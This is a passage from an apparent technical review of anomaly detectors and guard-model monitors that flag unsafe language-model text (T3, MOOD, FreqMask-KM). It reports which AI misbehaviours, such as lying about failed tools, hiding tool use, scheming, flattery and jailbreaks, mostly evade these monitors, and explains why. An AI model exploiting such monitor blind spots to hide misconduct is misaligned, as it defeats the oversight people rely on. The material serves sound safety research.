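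The safe set had about 40,000 examples, mostly instructions and questions written for AI assistants, from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. An appendix adds a fourth source, conversations from the AI company Anthropic. T3's training data included none of the harmful sets, which ranged from offensive social-media posts to requests for dangerous help.

The main error rates that Ganguly and colleagues report appear to be miss rates at 5% false alarms, the measure used earlier for the image classifiers, and the last column below treats them that way. The paper describes them as the share of safe texts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the figures don't fit that description. In a test with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, the rate for one version of T3 is 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 but not a whole number out of 1,500. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46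 attacks, it is 4.35%, or 2 out of 46. T3 here uses the one-class SVM.

| Harmful set | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Nearest neighbours, AUROC | T3, AUROC | T3, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 4% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 17% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 17% |
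| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 59% |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 68% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 88% |

T3 beats both distance rules by a wide margin on every set. It misses very little of the hate speech and offensive posts, but it misses more than half of the harmful requests, which are written in the same style as the safe instructions, in three of the four sets shown.

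T3's results also depend on the embedding model. Its published error rate on OffensEval rose from 2% to 40% with an embedding model of 8 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the smallest one in the main tests.

The contrast between posts and requests makes it unclear what T3 detects. In the first three rows, the safe texts are instructions to an assistant, while the harmful ones are comments and posts by members of the public. T3 could separate the two by genre without responding to toxicity. Testing it on harmless comments from the same websites would show whether it does this.

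T3's results also depend on the other texts in the test. Recall and coverage use a text's neighbours among the test texts, so they work best when many similar harmful texts are tested together. Those texts are then each other's nearest neighbours, so the ball around each one, which extends only as far as its neighbours, is small and contains no safe reference texts. A single harmful prompt among ordinary ones has only safe neighbours, so its ball extends further and is likely to include safe reference texts.

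An experiment that left out some of the four numbers suggests that T3 works much better when it can use the other test texts. With all four numbers, its error rate on four test sets was between 0.1% and 1.6%. With only precision and density, which don't use the other test texts, it was between 21% and 35%. An operator screening one prompt at a time should expect an error rate closer to the second range. Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into software that runs language models, to check text as the model writes it. In a test that measured speed but not detection, T3 scored 32 requests at a time and slowed generation by at most 6%.

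### Adding a distance detector to a guard model

In practice, an anomaly detector would usually supplement a safety classifier. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this combination. Its benchmark, MOOD, focuses on guard models, which are language models trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe.

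Commercial guard models have already been trained on most known kinds of failure, so it is hard to find unfamiliar ones to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore train their own guard model on 85,164 labelled conversations that leave out seven kinds of failure. They then measure how often it catches those seven when the threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

They combine the guard model with one or both of two anomaly scores. Perplexity measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the words of a new one. The other score fits a single Gaussian to the guard model's internal activations on safe conversations and takes the Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation from it. The combined score is

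$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{anomaly}}(x),$$

where $\lambda$ is as large as possible without lowering the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The choice of $\lambda$ thus uses none of the seven unfamiliar failures.

The table shows detection rates for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Unfamiliar failure | Guard model | + perplexity | + Mahalanobis | + both |
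|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
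| Mean of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both scores added, because they include an eighth set of *familiar* unsafe conversations. Every monitor in the table catches about 91% of that set. Over the seven unfamiliar sets, the gain is 7.9 percentage points.

Most of that gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. All four monitors still barely detect lying about tools, hiding tool use and writing insecure code. A perplexity score averages over the whole conversation, so a one-sentence lie about a failed tool hardly changes it, whereas flattery affects many words.

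How well the Mahalanobis distance works depends heavily on the encoder. In a guard model built on Qwen2.5 32B, Feng and colleagues found that activations for familiar conversations lie mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. The distance score improved detection most, in relative terms, for failures far from this line, such as insecure code, and less for flattery, which lay along it. A guard model trained to make one distinction may discard others, and a distance can't recover them. But training still helped overall. On Gemma 2 9B, a Gaussian fitted to the guard model's activations at the last token raised the published average by 6.0 points, compared with 0.6 for one fitted to the original language model's activations.

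The gain also varies with model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 monitor with both anomaly scores slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them. With Gemma 2 27B, however, adding both scores raised the published average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained this model with unsuitable settings.

The distance score can flag many harmless inputs. The guard model flagged none of 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

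Including just 20 harmless Swahili conversations in the data for the Gaussian lowered that figure to 7.6% and left average detection of unsafe conversations unchanged. It may seem surprising that so few examples can have such an effect, but the algebra explains it. Suppose $m$ added examples all lie at the same unfamiliar spot and join $N$ normal ones. They increase the variance in that direction, and the squared Mahalanobis distance of the spot then can't exceed about

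$$\frac{N}{m},$$

however far away it was before. With $N=40{,}000$ and $m=20$, the limit is 2,000. Distances in MOOD typically range from 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so a spot at the limit no longer stands out.

The repair also makes the distance score less sensitive to *harmful* Swahili conversations, because the Gaussian now allows more variation along the whole direction. Detecting those conversations therefore depends more on the guard model.

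### One centre for each cluster of activations

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect unsafe text without a guard model. It argues that distance-based detection can work in a language model's high-dimensional activations because each small neighbourhood of safe inputs uses only a few features.

These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a long list. For some of the models tested, it turns 4,096 activation values into 16,384 features, about 100 of which are active for a given input. Nearby inputs tend to share their active features.

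The simpler of their two detectors, FreqMask-KM, groups the safe inputs into clusters by their features and finds the mean $\mu_c$ of each cluster. It also selects a set $M$ of the features that are most often active in the safe data. The anomaly score of a new input with features $z$ is

$$s=\sum_{j\in M}\big|z_j-\mu_{c,j}\big|,$$

where $c$ is the cluster with the nearest mean. This is a ball rule with several centres. The second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, adapts the autoencoder slightly to each cluster and measures how badly it reconstructs a new input.

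Chen and colleagues used about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models. The unsafe examples were harmful requests, hateful language and attacks designed to make a model comply. The next table averages their results over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The last column is the share of unsafe inputs caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|
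| Deep SVDD | 0.49 | 6% |
| One-class SVM | 0.86 | 44% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one centre | 0.89 | 48% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.90 | 61% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.90 | 47% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.91 | 62% |
| Linear classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.99 | 94% |

Deep SVDD did no better than chance. On two of the five models its mean AUROC was 0.39, so unsafe inputs tended to be closer to its centre than safe ones, although the results varied a lot between runs. A plain Mahalanobis distance on the same activations reached 0.89 and 0.91 for those two models, so training an encoder to shrink the ball had destroyed a distinction that was present in the activations.

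The new detectors are competitive, but the evidence for local sparsity is mixed. A mixture of Gaussians performs about as well without selecting features. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit local sparsity "either explicitly by design" or through its built-in assumptions, but allowing for built-in assumptions makes the claim hard to test. FreqMask-KM uses the same selected features for every cluster. When Chen and colleagues chose features separately for each cluster, which should suit local structure better, the mean AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.79.

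Selecting features helped on two models, raising the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.90 on GPT-oss-20B and from 0.77 to 0.86 on Gemma 4 26B. On the other three large models, selecting features changed it by 0.01 or less.

The safe data has a low-dimensional structure. Within a typical cluster, about 20 directions account for 90% of the variance in three of the models, compared with 43 to 78 for the whole dataset. This makes it easier to estimate what is normal in each cluster, but it doesn't determine where unsafe inputs lie.

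Their theorem has the same scope. It compares FreqMask-KM, fitted to $n$ safe examples, with an ideal version fitted to the whole safe distribution, and bounds how often the two disagree on a new safe input. The part of the bound due to limited data shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\max}}{n\,\pi_{\min}}},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest number of selected features that vary within any one cluster and $\pi_{\min}$ is the share of inputs in the smallest cluster. The bound also includes errors in the clustering itself, which the theorem leaves open.

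The total number of features, $d_2$, enters through a second condition:

$$n\ge\frac{8}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{4d_2}{\delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and $\gamma$ is the difference in frequency between the last selected feature and the first one left out. Doubling $d_2$ barely changes the right-hand side, which is the theorem's main advantage.

The gap $\gamma$ is a more serious obstacle. With 16,384 features, $\delta=0.05$ and all 206,000 examples, the condition requires the last selected feature's frequency to exceed the next one's by at least 2.3 percentage points. If a detector selects 200 features, the average gap between neighbours in the ranking can't exceed 0.5 percentage points, so the condition probably fails in many of the experiments. Failing it needn't hurt detection, because two features with almost equal frequencies may be interchangeable,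 but the theorem then gives no guarantee.

Chen and colleagues state that the theorem concerns only the safe data. Whether unsafe inputs have higher scores depends on the unsafe distribution and can't be determined from local sparsity.

### Unfamiliar and harmful are different properties

All these detectors measure unfamiliarity, but operators usually want to find harm. A detector may therefore miss a request for dangerous instructions written in everyday language, or flag a harmless question in a rare language.

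Ganguly and colleagues found a clear case of the first kind in a dataset from Anthropic that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. They treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Paired responses often differ by only a few words, and the preferred ones also contain profanity. No method they tried did much better than chance. A distance can't separate texts whose embeddings are nearly identical, even if one is much worse than the other.

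Disguising a harmful request doesn't always make it look familiar, though. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 attacks that present a harmful request as a student's question. The safe texts in that test came from a single source, Dolly, so the attacks may have stood out by their style. T3 might do worse if its safe set included many real questions from students.

Chen and colleagues tested for the opposite error by adding two harmless sources that were missing from the safe training data, one of sentence-completion exercises and one of helpful conversations. Counting these as safe inputs lowered FreqMask-KM's AUROC across the six models from a range of 0.76 to 0.94 to a range of 0.27 to 0.75, with three models below 0.5. The detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar harmless inputs, depending on the model.

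They fixed this with labelled examples. For each cluster $c$, they replaced the score $s$ with $a_c s+b_c$ and chose $a_c$ and $b_c$ using 1% of the unsafe data, 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data and half of the familiar safe data. The AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model, and the detector flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless inputs.

The repair works because unsafe inputs and unfamiliar harmless inputs gather in different clusters. Half of the unsafe inputs fell into two to nine of the 50 to 200 clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless inputs fell into one to three others. The constant $b_c$ can raise the score of a whole cluster where unsafe inputs are common and lower it where harmless ones are.

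By then the detector has learned from unsafe examples, so it is no longer a one-class method. Using 1% of the unsafe data can also mean labelling more than 600 examples, since on one model a single cluster contained 60,372 unsafe inputs. The harmless test inputs came from the same two sources as the calibration examples, and a third unfamiliar source could cause the same false alarms again.

Tests of over-refusal, the rejection of acceptable requests, need similar care. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that language models often refuse because they sound dangerous. Ganguly and colleagues cite T3's error rates of 22% and 25% on this benchmark as evidence that it rarely over-refuses. But these figures appear to be the shares of toxic prompts T3 missed when its false-alarm rate was fixed at 5%. T3 had also trained on 3,500 safe prompts from the same benchmark, which made the difficult prompts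 familiar. The result therefore doesn't show how often T3 would flag them after training only on ordinary instructions.

T3's AUROC on harmful prompts stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 across 14 languages. But the tests had no matching set of harmless prompts in each language, so some of the detections may be due to the language itself. MOOD's Swahili conversations show how large that effect can be for a distance score.

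Suppose 100,000 conversations include 100 harmful ones of the seven kinds in MOOD and 1,000 harmless ones in Swahili. At the rates measured for Gemma 2 9B, the guard model alone catches about 31 of the harmful conversations and flags none of the Swahili ones. Adding the Mahalanobis score catches about 7 more harmful conversations but also flags 984 of the Swahili ones. With 20 Swahili examples added to the safe data, the monitor catches the same 7 extra harmful conversations but flags only 76 of the Swahili ones. In both cases, the monitor also flags about 1% of the familiar safe conversations, or roughly 990.
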